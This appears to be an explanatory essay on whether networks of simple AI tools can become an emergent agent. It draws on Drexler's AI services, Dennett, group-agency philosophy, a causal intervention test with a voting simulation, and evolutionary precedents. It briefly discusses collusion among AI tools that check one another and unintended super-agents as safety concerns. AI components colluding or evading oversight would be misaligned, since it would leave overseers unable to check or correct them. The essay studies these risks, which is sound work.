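# Agency from non-agentic parts: evolution, institutions and markets as precedents for AI

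## Why look to evolution, institutions and markets when thinking about AI tools?

Studies of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) have usually pictured it as an agent, a system that pursues goals over time and changes its approach when something gets in the way. Much of the AI people use is simpler. A translation program turns one text into another and stops, and a forecasting program returns a number. But many such programs can work together, and it is an open question whether the collection could behave like an agent, or give rise to one, even if none of the programs is an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts the accidental formation of a "super-agent" from simpler systems among the key problems of AI safety.

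No large collection of AI tools has run long enough for anyone to observe whether it becomes an agent, so people who write about the question turn to older systems. Natural selection produced animals with aims despite having none itself. Government offices, companies and markets produce results that perhaps no participant chose. These precedents are not equally useful, because only evolution started from parts that were not agents. Offices, companies and markets consist of people, who already had goals before they joined.

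### An example, and the terms

Suppose a retailer buys four AI tools from four suppliers and its engineers connect them. One forecasts demand from past sales. Another orders stock to match the forecast, at the lowest unit price it can find. A third spends a fixed share of revenue on advertising, wherever a pound brings in the most sales. The fourth ranks job applicants and fills as many posts as the forecast implies. After a good month the forecast rises, the purchasing tool orders more and gets a bulk discount, the advertising budget grows with revenue, new staff arrive, and the next month is better still. Someone who watched the firm for a year might well conclude that it wanted to grow, even though none of the four programs represents the firm's growth.

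The retailer's tools show goal-like behaviour, which is behaviour that tends toward some outcome, whether or not anything represents that outcome as a goal. Growth picks up again after a bad week, and it would have started from many different levels of sales. Many surprising effects of whole systems are not goal-like, because they do not tend toward any particular outcome. One example is the US stock market's loss of about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites as a case of trading algorithms caught in a feedback loop.

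An agent is something more. It is a system whose behaviour one predicts best by treating it as choosing actions that serve a goal, and it would choose differently if circumstances changed. The first half of this definition follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. The second half is the main test in the retailer's case: whether, if the advertising platform tripled its prices, the connected tools would find another way to keep the firm growing or growth would stall. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) includes a similar requirement in its definition of functional agency. A system has functional agency to the degree that it acts toward goals, models the outcomes of its actions, and adapts when the link between actions and outcomes changes. The paper also argues, but does not demonstrate, that a system can have a lot of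 functional agency purely through the interactions of much simpler agents.

An AI tool is an AI system that does a bounded task on request and pursues nothing between requests. A component is any part of a larger system, so a cell, an employee, a trader and an AI tool are all components. An AI tool ecosystem consists of many AI tools and agents that call on, feed and compete with one another, along with the people and firms that run them. The definition includes people because they determine a good part of what a system like the retailer does when they set the budgets, buy the tools and drop the ones that disappoint.

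### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most developed case for thinking about advanced AI as a collection of tools. Drexler argues that researchers borrowed an idealised model of a human decision maker, and with it assumptions that suit animals. They pictured an intelligent system as a single individual that learns from its own experience, modifies itself, runs continuously and cares about the state of the world. AI systems don't need any of these traits. Engineers can assemble them from components, train them on pooled data, replace them with newer versions, start them on demand and give them specific tasks.

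His alternative is called comprehensive AI services. A service is what an AI tool provides, and he treats general intelligence as a property of the whole range of services. The range is open-ended because one of the services is developing new ones, so if no existing system can do a job, a development service builds one that can. Agents are one class of product among others. Automated research and development drives progress, and it does not have to take place inside a single mind.

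Drexler reported that people in informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed that the whole range of AI tools could still amount to one enormous agent, and he called the case for this "extraordinarily weak". His argument begins with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a chooser's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, it acts as though it had assigned a utility $u(o)$ to every outcome $o$ and picked the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$. Drexler accepts the theorem but denies that much follows from it. A system that never acts meets the conditions, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no second choice that could conflict with the first. A translation service can use any amount of knowledge to translate a sentence without pursuing any outcome beyond the translation.

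The utilities of several services also do not combine into a utility for the set. There is no canonical way to add them, because the theorem leaves the zero and unit of each scale arbitrary. $u$ and $10u + 3$ describe the same preferences, but the choice between them can change which action gives the highest sum. In the retailer's case, the purchasing tool minimises price per item and the advertising tool maximises sales per pound spent, and neither objective includes an exchange rate between a penny off a carton and one more sale. Drexler also cites a result from game theory that rational agents who interact can reach an outcome where all of them could have done better. For example, the advertising tool may spend heavily on a product line that the purchasing tool has just cut back, a loss that a single maximiser of some common total would avoid.

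Drexler adds that customers often want services to compete, as when one proposes a plan and another criticises it. Services that are fixed functions cannot collude, because they cannot negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes.

His further objection, that the two models are structurally different, seems weaker. He points out that anyone dealing with a set of agents can choose to talk to one of them or to its competitor, a choice that disappears if the set is really a single entity. The models do differ in this way, but a model can leave out structure and still be useful. For example, a customer can call a company's sales desk or its complaints desk, yet people still predict companies tolerably well by attributing aims to them.

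Drexler's argument refutes the inference from "every part is rational" to "the whole is a rational agent". He writes that it would be strange to expect sets of services to collapse "necessarily or naturally" into utility-maximising agents. The argument shows that this collapse isn't necessary. It is harder to show that it wouldn't happen naturally, because that depends on the pressures acting on the services, such as which ones customers keep and which ones developers copy, and a theorem about utility functions doesn't cover those pressures.

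Shortly after that passage, Drexler grants that people could combine services into a complete agent if they wished. More awkwardly, he also grants that evolutionary pressures made powerful agents out of "lesser cognitive systems", our own ancestors, and so the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour in AI "must be a real concern". He expects it to take a manageable form, in which perverse interactions among services are routine, researchers get used to them, and no world-transforming agent suddenly appears.

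### Earlier comparisons

People compared institutions to artificial creatures long before computers existed. Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" in the seventeenth century (Danzig, 2022, *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*).

More recently, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that people worried about intelligent machines had overlooked corporations, the artificial agents they already lived among. A corporation holds knowledge in its databases, its memos and, mostly, its employees' heads, and it draws conclusions through its business procedures. Kuipers's best evidence that a large corporation is distinct from its members is Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the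 same agent. He acknowledged that the dismissal was also a political struggle among senior managers, which he compared to the balance of stimulating and inhibiting signals that determines which neuron fires. He conceded that nobody could tell a tiny company's agency from its founders'.

The Apple case shows that a company can act against its most powerful member, but it is less clear whether the company itself acted or a coalition of the other managers did. Kuipers's definition of an agent is too loose to settle this. He took it from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Software that reads files and writes to a screen qualifies. By that standard, each of the retailer's four tools was an agent before anyone connected it to the others,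 so the question of how agency arises from non-agentic parts does not come up. Kuipers comes closest to that question when he briefly speculates about a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no humans as workers or shareholders.

Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, compared the same things for a different purpose. In his account, markets, bureaucracies and machine-learning systems are all artificial intelligences, because they reduce the world to narrow inputs (prices, entries on forms, bits) and find patterns in those inputs without understanding causes. He credits them with intelligence but with hardly any goals. He calls markets "mindless and purposeless", quoting the political scientist Charles Lindblom, and says the lower levels of a bureaucracy follow rules more than they weigh consequences. His comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that a collection of AI tools would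 be an agent, but its history is useful. Markets, bureaucracies and machines exchange data and reshape one another, as species in an ecosystem do, and societies took centuries to develop the auditors, inspectors and courts that keep markets and bureaucracies in check. Danzig expected societies to have far less time to develop checks on machine intelligence. He also thought the most pressing danger was what bureaucracies and markets would do with the machines.

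By 2026 Kuipers's company without people had become a forecast. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list several routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, including one through group agents, which are organised collections that count as agents in their own right. Their example is the fully automated corporation. Drawing on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, they suggest that such a body might have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. People might design one, or it might emerge from a market in AI services and tools. They cite Drexler for the second possibility, which is a little odd because he denied that competing services can usefully count as a single agent. They call the route plausible but give no existing example. The members they have in mind are also human-level agents from the start, so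 the route they describe is one of agents combining into a bigger agent.

Genewein and colleagues describe today's AI collectives as often consisting of generalist agents, which specialise only through their prompts or by dividing the work among themselves. A question about tools that are not agents therefore covers only some of the AI systems now in use, and the definition of an AI tool ecosystem has to include both agents and non-agents.

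### Three claims

It is easy to run together three claims about these precedents, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The claim evolution supports best is that a process without goals can produce agents. Something similar could happen with AI if suppliers kept releasing variants of the purchasing tool and customers kept whichever variant got the best terms. After enough rounds, the surviving variant could plan months ahead and bluff in negotiations, even if the ecosystem that produced it were not itself an agent.

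Kuipers makes a different claim about Apple, that a whole can itself be an agent. The retailer would be an example if its connected tools always shifted money to whatever kept the firm growing, even though no single tool had the job of looking for substitutes. For instance, the tools might move money from advertising into discounts when advertising became too expensive, then into a loyalty scheme when discounts stopped working.

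A much more modest claim is that a system as a whole shows goal-like effects without being an agent. For example, when advertising becomes too expensive, a loop that depends on it to drive growth slows down, and growth stops. Drexler calls this kind of drift a tropism, the biological term for a plant's turning toward light. He applies the term to tendencies, such as growth, that in agents would be called instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals.

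Drexler's two passages can both be true of the same ecosystem, though they look contradictory. In the passage on utility functions, he denies that a set of services must be an agent, while in the one on our ancestors he grants that a mindless process can make agents.

The claims also call for different remedies. If selection has turned the purchasing tool into an agent, an engineer can test and withdraw that tool. If the retailer merely drifts toward growth, the owners can weaken the drift by fixing the advertising budget at a flat sum instead of a share of revenue. But if the retailer as a whole is an agent, it will respond to the flat sum by looking for another way to grow, and withdrawing one tool may change very little, much as Apple carried on without Jobs.

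## How can one tell whether a collection of parts is an agent?

Whether the retailer's owners can stop its growth by withdrawing one tool depends on whether the connected tools form an agent. Watching the firm grow isn't enough to tell whether they do, because a feedback loop and an agent can look the same until something disturbs them.

### Predicting with goals

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use its material makeup and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we ignore the material and assume the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe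 and want, given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act on those wants based on those beliefs.

Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably, and in quantity, really does have beliefs. He considered this an objective fact, though one that people can detect only by taking the stance. The stance's predictions have to succeed. He compared it with astrology, which would pick out a class of "astrological systems" if it could predict anyone's life.

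The intentional stance works on too many things. Dennett's examples run from people and chess computers down to clams, thermostats and lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. If a thermostat has beliefs, four connected business programs surely do too, and their owners learn very little from calling them an agent. Dennett did exclude his lectern. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post about his view, explains that he did so because crediting it with purposes adds nothing to what one could already predict. The post objects that Dennett holds two conflicting views: that being an agent consists in people's success at treating something as one, and that there are objective limits on when they may do so. These views seem compatible if the limits come from comparing predictions made with and without the intentional stance.

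Jørgensen and colleagues state the difficulty mathematically. Suppose a system values all outcomes equally, so that $U(o) = 5$ for every outcome $o$. Every action then maximises its utility, so whatever it does counts as rational. Drexler lists this "indifferent agent" among the trivial cases that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The description fits any system and never makes a false prediction, because it is compatible with any behaviour. The claim that something has a goal is informative only if some behaviour would count against it.

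### Beliefs, aims and the capacity to act on them

Philosophers who write about groups have often required more than predictability for agency. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit set three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must have beliefs (representational states), desires or preferences (motivational states), and the ability to process both so as to act on them. List and Pettit argue that organisations such as companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet these conditions. The third is difficult for groups because majority votes can produce contradictory judgements even when each voter is consistent.

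The retailer's tools meet the condition on beliefs fairly easily, since the forecast represents next month's demand and other tools act on it. It is much less clear that the system has a desire for growth, since no single tool aims at growth. On List and Pettit's functional conception, anything that plays the part of a desire is one, so the loop's tendency to resume growing after a bad week might count. But a desire for growth would also lead the firm to try something else when its usual method failed, and someone would have to interfere with the loop to find out whether it does that.

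### A test based on interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as an agent when a simpler model, with one goal-directed decision-maker in place of the group, correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the members. Their account relies entirely on such interventions and does not consider inner states.

The analyst begins with a detailed model of the system. It contains ordinary variables, such as a price or an order, and each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism of a decision is a policy, which specifies what the decision-maker does for each thing it might observe. Mechanisms can depend on one another. For example, a buyer may adopt a new policy because a supplier has changed its pricing rule. A component is an agent with a given utility function if its policy is a rational response under that function, whatever the other mechanisms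 are. A rational response here is usually a best response, the policy with the highest expected utility when everything else stays fixed.

The indifferent agent still counts as an agent by this definition, so Jørgensen and colleagues add the notion of a non-trivial agent, which must follow different policies under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A thermostat reacts to its input by turning the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but this is a single policy, so the thermostat does not qualify. If someone rewired the boiler so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, whereas an agent that wanted a warm room would reverse the rule.

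Next comes the simpler model. The analyst decides which parts of the detailed system correspond to each of its variables, and may leave some parts out. Two translations connect the models. One, $\tau$, turns the values of the detailed variables $V$ into values of the simpler variables $V^*$. The other, $\omega$, turns an intervention $y$ on the detailed mechanisms into an intervention on the simpler ones. There are then two ways to predict the effect of $y$. The analyst can work out what happens in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and work out what happens in the simpler model. The simpler model passes if both give the same probabilities,

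$$P_{y}(\tau(V)) = P^*_{\omega(y)}(V^*),$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, including the case where nobody intervenes at all. If the model passes, and its decision-maker is a non-trivial agent, the group has earned the description.

### A reward seeker made of two parts

Their main example is the actor-critic design, which is common in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems through rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is to predict accurately, for instance by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that arrives. Neither part maximises the reward itself, since the actor maximises only the critic's prediction of it.

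In the simplest version there are two actions and two states of the world, each numbered 0 and 1. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and $r_j$ the probability of a reward in state $j$. The most accurate critic gives action $a$ the score

$$q_a = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1.$$

Suppose action 1 leads to state 1 80% of the time and action 0 does so 20% of the time, while state 1 brings a reward 90% of the time and state 0 does so 10% of the time. Action 1 then scores 0.74 and action 0 scores 0.26, so the actor takes action 1. Swapping the reward probabilities of the two states also swaps the scores, and the actor changes to action 0. A single agent that wanted reward would make the same choices for any values of $s$ and $r$, so the one-agent model passes.

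This clears up a puzzle about incentives. A standard method for inferring incentives from a causal diagram implies that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, although the system as a whole seems to have one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that one could draw the pair as a single agent, but Jørgensen and colleagues say that Kenton's group gave no argument for it.

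The actor and critic together clearly have a goal that neither has alone, but they are not an example of agency from non-agentic parts, because each is a best responder with its own utility. The result also depends on the critic continuing to learn. If an engineer froze the critic's scores at 0.26 and 0.74 and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1 even though it would now be the worse one.

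Although the actor and critic form one agent despite having different objectives, components with identical objectives can fail to form one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents that each respond optimally to the other's choice can get stuck choosing 0, since neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model fails because it doesn't predict this outcome. If each agent correctly expected the other to adapt to its choice, both would choose 1 and the pair would count as one agent. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about one another as well as on what they want.

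### Parts with fixed policies

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove (Proposition 16) that merging components into a higher-level decision-maker does not produce a non-trivial agent if every component's policy stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are. This holds for any number of components.

The result assumes that the simpler model passes the test, that each setting of its mechanisms can be brought about by some intervention on the detailed system, and that the translation keeps distinct any inputs to the decision-maker that differ in the detailed model. Any two sets of circumstances in the simpler model then correspond to interventions on the detailed system outside the merged components. Since the merged components have fixed policies, they respond to any given input in the same way in both cases. Because the translation keeps different inputs distinct, the merged decision-maker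 also responds in the same way, whereas a non-trivial agent would have to respond differently for at least one such pair.

When the translation blurs the inputs, a system that hasn't changed can appear to adapt. Imagine a purchasing tool that orders ice cream on hot days and soup on cold ones. If a model records only that the shop is open, and not the temperature, the tool will appear to switch its policy from ice cream to soup when the climate cools, even though it is still following the same rule.

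Drexler makes this point informally when he remarks that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt. He also suggests preventing collusion between AI tools that check one another's answers by using fixed copies without memory, so that earlier decisions cannot affect later ones. Such components would satisfy the proposition's condition on policies. The retailer's tools would also satisfy it if their rules never changed, and the firm would then not be an agent, however fast it grew.

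In practice, people usually do change the rules. Suppliers retrain their tools on newer data, and the retailer's engineers replace those that perform badly. Even if every tool is fixed between updates, the policies may still shift with circumstances from year to year. Neither Drexler's remark nor the proposition covers the system over that longer period, unless the people updating the tools also follow fixed policies.

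What the proposition implies about a system can also depend on how the analyst models it. The advertising tool puts money wherever a pound brings in the most sales. If the model includes last month's sales figures as an input, the tool's policy is fixed because it always applies the same formula. If the model leaves the figures out, the same tool seems to change its policy whenever customers change their habits, and the proposition no longer applies. So a fixed program that reads enough about its surroundings could adapt in every way that matters to the owners and still, under one model, not count as a non-trivial agent. It would therefore be rash to treat a system as harmless because its parts are fixed in this sense.

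### Countries as agents: a simulation

Exact agreement between two models is a demanding test for a real group, so Jørgensen and colleagues tried an approximate version on a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is $aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$, where $q$ is the country's own pollution, $Q$ is the world total, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary from person to person. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and are harmed by the world total. The interventions lower individual citizens' values of $a$, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might.

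The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sampled interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. They then tested the predictions on 500 further interventions, under three voting rules.

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country adopts the pollution level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, each country picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would occur without intervention, averaged over draws for the random dictator. The errors below are mean absolute errors in pollution,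 summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The VCG result was bound to be good. The sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so under VCG each country is exactly the kind of agent the simpler model assumes, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect estimates. Drexler's complaint that utilities have no canonical sum also has little force here, because the rule specifies the sum and uses payments to sustain it. Median voting is more informative, since nothing guarantees in advance that a country that follows its median voter will behave like an agent with this sort of utility.

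The random dictator result is harder to interpret, because a failed fit can mean either that there is no country-level agent or that the network didn't find it. At any moment a perfectly rational person is in charge of each country, but the next draw may put someone with different preferences in charge, so it makes sense that no single goal predicts what the country does. The lottery also adds noise that neither the model nor the baseline can predict, which is why both errors are so large. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the result as showing how difficult it is to learn a translation for this rule.

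They present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. All citizens have the same form of utility function, with values from fairly narrow ranges, and their votes settle into an equilibrium. The simpler model also assumes that an intervention changes a country's appetite for pollution but not its sensitivity to the world total. This assumption holds for VCG but is a guess for the other rules.

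The baseline is also a weak comparison, because it ignores the interventions. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, with no agents in it, might do as well as the model that treats countries as agents. The simulation shows that treating these countries as agents predicts them well, but the definition of an agent requires that this be the best way to predict them, which the simulation doesn't show. The citizens were also rational agents from the start, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave groups of language models to future work.

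### Talking to the members separately

This test makes it easier to assess Drexler's structural objection that one can address the members of a set separately. A model with several agents is indeed not equivalent to a model with one, but the test does not require equivalence, because $\omega$ need not cover everything one could do to the detailed system. For example, an engineer can overwrite the critic's scores in an actor-critic system. The one-agent model has no counterpart for that change, but it still predicts the effect of every change to the rewards.

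A single-agent model can also still work when interventions target individual members. In the voting simulation, the interventions changed citizens' preferences individually and by different amounts, but the model with five agents still predicted most of the effect under VCG and median voting.

Drexler's objection still holds, but only as a practical warning that a single-agent model may leave out the interventions an overseer needs. If the retailer's owners can use a rival forecasting tool to check the figures from their current one, they cannot predict what the check would reveal from a model of the firm as a single agent, and the model may lead them to overlook the possibility of checking.

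### Agency as a social attribution

Timaite and Castelle (2025) raise a different objection in *Agents Without Agency*. They argue from sociology and linguistic anthropology that agency is a status that emerges from social interaction and can vary with the observer and the legal or technical setting. If so, agency isn't a property of the system, and no test of the system's behaviour could find it. They add that companies may have a motive to persuade the public that their AI models are agents, since this can shift blame from the developer to the software.

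*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a related view from the ethicist Manuel Velasquez, who held that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He thought that people literally have intentions because they have conscious minds, while groups have them only "as if", either by analogy with people or because somebody, often a court, has decided to treat them that way. List disagrees, arguing that social scientists can make sense of what firms, courts and states do only by representing them as goal-directed agents, and that this is a good reason to regard their agency as real.

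Timaite and Castelle have a strong case about responsibility. A corporation can own property and be sued in its own name because the law allows it, and nobody has to predict its behaviour first. But the retailer's owners want to know whether growth will stop if they fix the advertising budget at a flat sum, and no convention can settle that. Velasquez's "as if" is enough for their purpose. If the firm finds a way around every limit on its growth, they have the same problem whether or not it has a mind that wants to grow. List's claim that there is no other way to make sense of such behaviour is stronger than the owners need. Testing it would require a comparison with models without agents, which the voting simulation lacks.

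The causal test partly answers the objection that agency is only a convenience for predictors with limited powers. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's account of such an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict Wall Street particle by particle, with no need to see brokers, bids or buildings. But a simpler model passes or fails the causal test whether or not anyone needs the model. A Martian who compared the actor-critic pair with a single reward seeker would find the same match that Jørgensen and colleagues found.

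The observer chooses the variables, the translations and the range of interventions, and Jørgensen and colleagues say that any further restrictions on how interventions are translated must come from the context. These choices can change the verdict, as the advertising tool shows. Two people who disagree about whether the retailer is an agent may just have modelled it differently, for example if only one of them counted the engineers who replace the tools as part of the firm.

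## How does a process without goals produce organisms that have them?

It is usually clear where a dog begins and ends, whereas whether the retailer counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundaries. If the dog's owner moves the food bowl, the dog goes looking for it. Its remote ancestors were single cells that could not do this, and no one planned the steps in between. An account of those steps has to explain both how creatures came to pursue goals and how many separate cells came to form one creature.

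### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection in 1970. Members of a population must differ in their traits (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents in those traits (heredity). And the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves (differences in reproduction). If the fastest rabbits escape foxes but their young are no faster than other young rabbits, the population does not get faster.

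The conditions for natural selection don't require genes, or even individual organisms. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) applies them to clumps of yeast cells, which can adapt as clumps only if the clumps reproduce and pass on differences that affect their reproduction.

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, put the same idea into an equation. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it is

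$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of some trait in parent $i$, such as its height, and $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in the average value from the parents' generation to their offspring's. Fitness, $w_i$, is the share of the offspring that descend from parent $i$, divided by that parent's share of its own generation, so the average fitness is always 1. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)$ measures selection, and is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. $\Delta z_i$ is the average trait value of parent $i$'s offspring minus the parent's own value. The term $\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$ measures the effect of everything that happens in transmission, including copying errors, by averaging these differences with more weight on parents with more offspring.

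Suppose half of a population has a trait that raises the average number of offspring from 1.0 to 1.1. Let $z$ be 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest, so that $\bar z$ is the carriers' share. The average number of offspring is 1.05, which makes the carriers' fitness $1.1/1.05 \approx 1.048$. A covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) \approx (0.5 \times 1.048) - (1 \times 0.5) \approx 0.024.$$

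If the offspring match their parents exactly, the transmission term is zero and the carriers' share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If 2% of the carriers' offspring fail to inherit the trait, the term is about −0.010 and the share rises to 51.3%.

A rare trait spreads slowly at first. Gardner shows that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait, and a trait that almost nobody has varies little. If one member in 1,000 carries it, the share rises from 0.1% to only 0.11% in a generation. But the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which starts at 1:999, grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. The carriers become a majority after 73 generations and pass 99% after 121, because $\ln(99 \times 999)/\ln 1.1 \approx 120.7$. Those 121 generations would take two and a half days for a bacterium that divides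 every half hour and about 3,000 years for humans.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it cannot be wrong, but it predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitnesses. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that, and that the equation likewise defines selection. The definition compares parents with the offspring they actually had and includes no target outcome. The carriers in the example would spread in the same way whether the trait was sharper eyesight or a habit of pushing siblings out of the nest.

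Eyes and brains evolved through a very long series of changes, in each of which a new trait spread through a population. Each change started from a variant that happened to arise in a population that earlier changes had already altered.

### From following a rule to having a goal

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food without anything we would call a goal. It swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, typically for about a second. When one or more reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a largely random direction.

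The cell cannot steer toward food, but it can change how often it tumbles. Its receptors respond to chemicals such as the amino acid aspartate, and enzymes reset the receptors' sensitivity over the next few seconds. This delay acts as a short memory, letting the cell compare the present concentration with the recent one. If the concentration is rising, the cell is less likely to tumble, so runs toward higher concentrations last longer. Biologists call this chemotaxis. In a tube so narrow that a cell could only swim up or down the concentration gradient, upward runs might average 1.5 seconds and downward runs one second. The cell would then spend 60% of its swimming time going up the gradient, even though it picked every direction at random.

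In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, compares concentrations over time. They abruptly mixed the cells into a stronger solution of an attractant, so that the concentration rose but was the same everywhere. For a while the cells swam with hardly any tumbles, as if they were heading toward a higher concentration, although there was none to reach. Julius Adler had shown in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals it cannot use as food, if they fit its receptors.

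Chemotaxis is goal-like behaviour, since it brings cells to food from many starting points and after many disturbances. But if an attractant became poisonous in a way the receptors could not detect, the cell would still swim toward it, just as a thermostat would keep switching on a boiler that someone had rewired to cool the room. The cell's rule for swimming would change only over generations, as cells that happened to have a different rule left more descendants.

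Some animals, unlike the bacterium, can act on a representation of an outcome they want. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made some of them ill after eating the pellets, in sessions without the lever. When the lever was returned but no longer delivered pellets, those rats pressed it less than rats that still liked the food. Pressing had never made them ill, so a simple habit of pressing when they saw the lever would have been as strong as before. The natural explanation is that the rats represented what the lever produced and no longer wanted it. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after the pellets had been paired with illness. The same animal can therefore act on a goal or on a habit, and finding out which requires changing the value of the outcome.

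An animal that represents goals can revise its behaviour in an afternoon, whereas a lineage of bacteria needs many generations. This helps when food keeps turning up in new places, but nervous tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, and bacteria are very successful without it. Selection produces agents in some circumstances but has no general tendency to replace other organisms with them.

### Why organisms don't aim at fitness

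The rat's goal was a pellet rather than fitness, and hardly any organism has fitness as its goal. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby describe organisms as executing adaptations, meaning that they act on dispositions that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those dispositions help them do the same. Sea turtles that hatch at night crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon. For millions of years that was the sea, but now a hotel is sometimes brighter, and the hatchlings crawl toward it instead. Dennett calls the reason for crawling toward the light a free-floating rationale, because it was a good reason that no turtle ever represented.

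Price's equation helps explain why selection works through dispositions like this one. An organism's fitness depends on its lineage's share of the next generation, which nobody can count until the offspring exist, often after the parent is dead. But the organism can sense brightness and sweetness when it makes a choice. A disposition to pursue them spreads if organisms that have it tend to leave more offspring, and it can persist long after that connection has ended. People may be the only animals able to think about their fitness, yet most of them use contraception, and men don't pay sperm banks to accept their donations, as they would if they aimed at fitness.

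Biologists predict much animal behaviour quite well by assuming that animals maximise fitness. The assumption works where the environment resembles the one in which their dispositions evolved, though it has exceptions even there. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, note that evolutionary theory predicts consistent, fitness-maximising choices, but that researchers have repeatedly found humans and other animals violating this prediction. An animal's own goals usually predict its behaviour better than fitness does, as becomes clear when circumstances change.

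### Many cells, one organism

A dog is also a collection of cells whose ancestors lived and reproduced separately. The transition to multicellular life happened too long ago for anyone to observe, so Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, tried to bring about its early stages in the laboratory. They started with ten populations of baker's yeast, a single-celled fungus. Every day they grew each population in a shaken tube, let the tube stand for 45 minutes, and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh medium. Clusters of cells sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to be transferred. After a week the researchers replaced the wait with ten seconds in a gentle centrifuge.

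After 60 transfers, branching clusters that look like snowflakes dominated all ten populations. The clusters were 34% fitter than single cells under this regime, but apparently about 10% less fit without it. They form because daughter cells fail to separate from their mothers after division. A cluster reproduces by shedding a branch, which grows for several hours before it starts to shed branches of its own.

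Ratcliff and colleagues then tested whether selection now acted on clusters rather than cells. They took yeast that already grew as snowflakes and gave it 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle, for 35 more transfers. In the 5-minute treatment, the clusters more than doubled the size at which they first reproduced, a trait that a single cell doesn't have. Some cells also died in a way that benefited only the cluster. Their deaths left weak points where branches could break off, so a large cluster produced more and smaller offspring. In offspring clusters with any dead cells, the cell at the point of separation was dead 76% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Dying cells never made up more than 2% of a strain.

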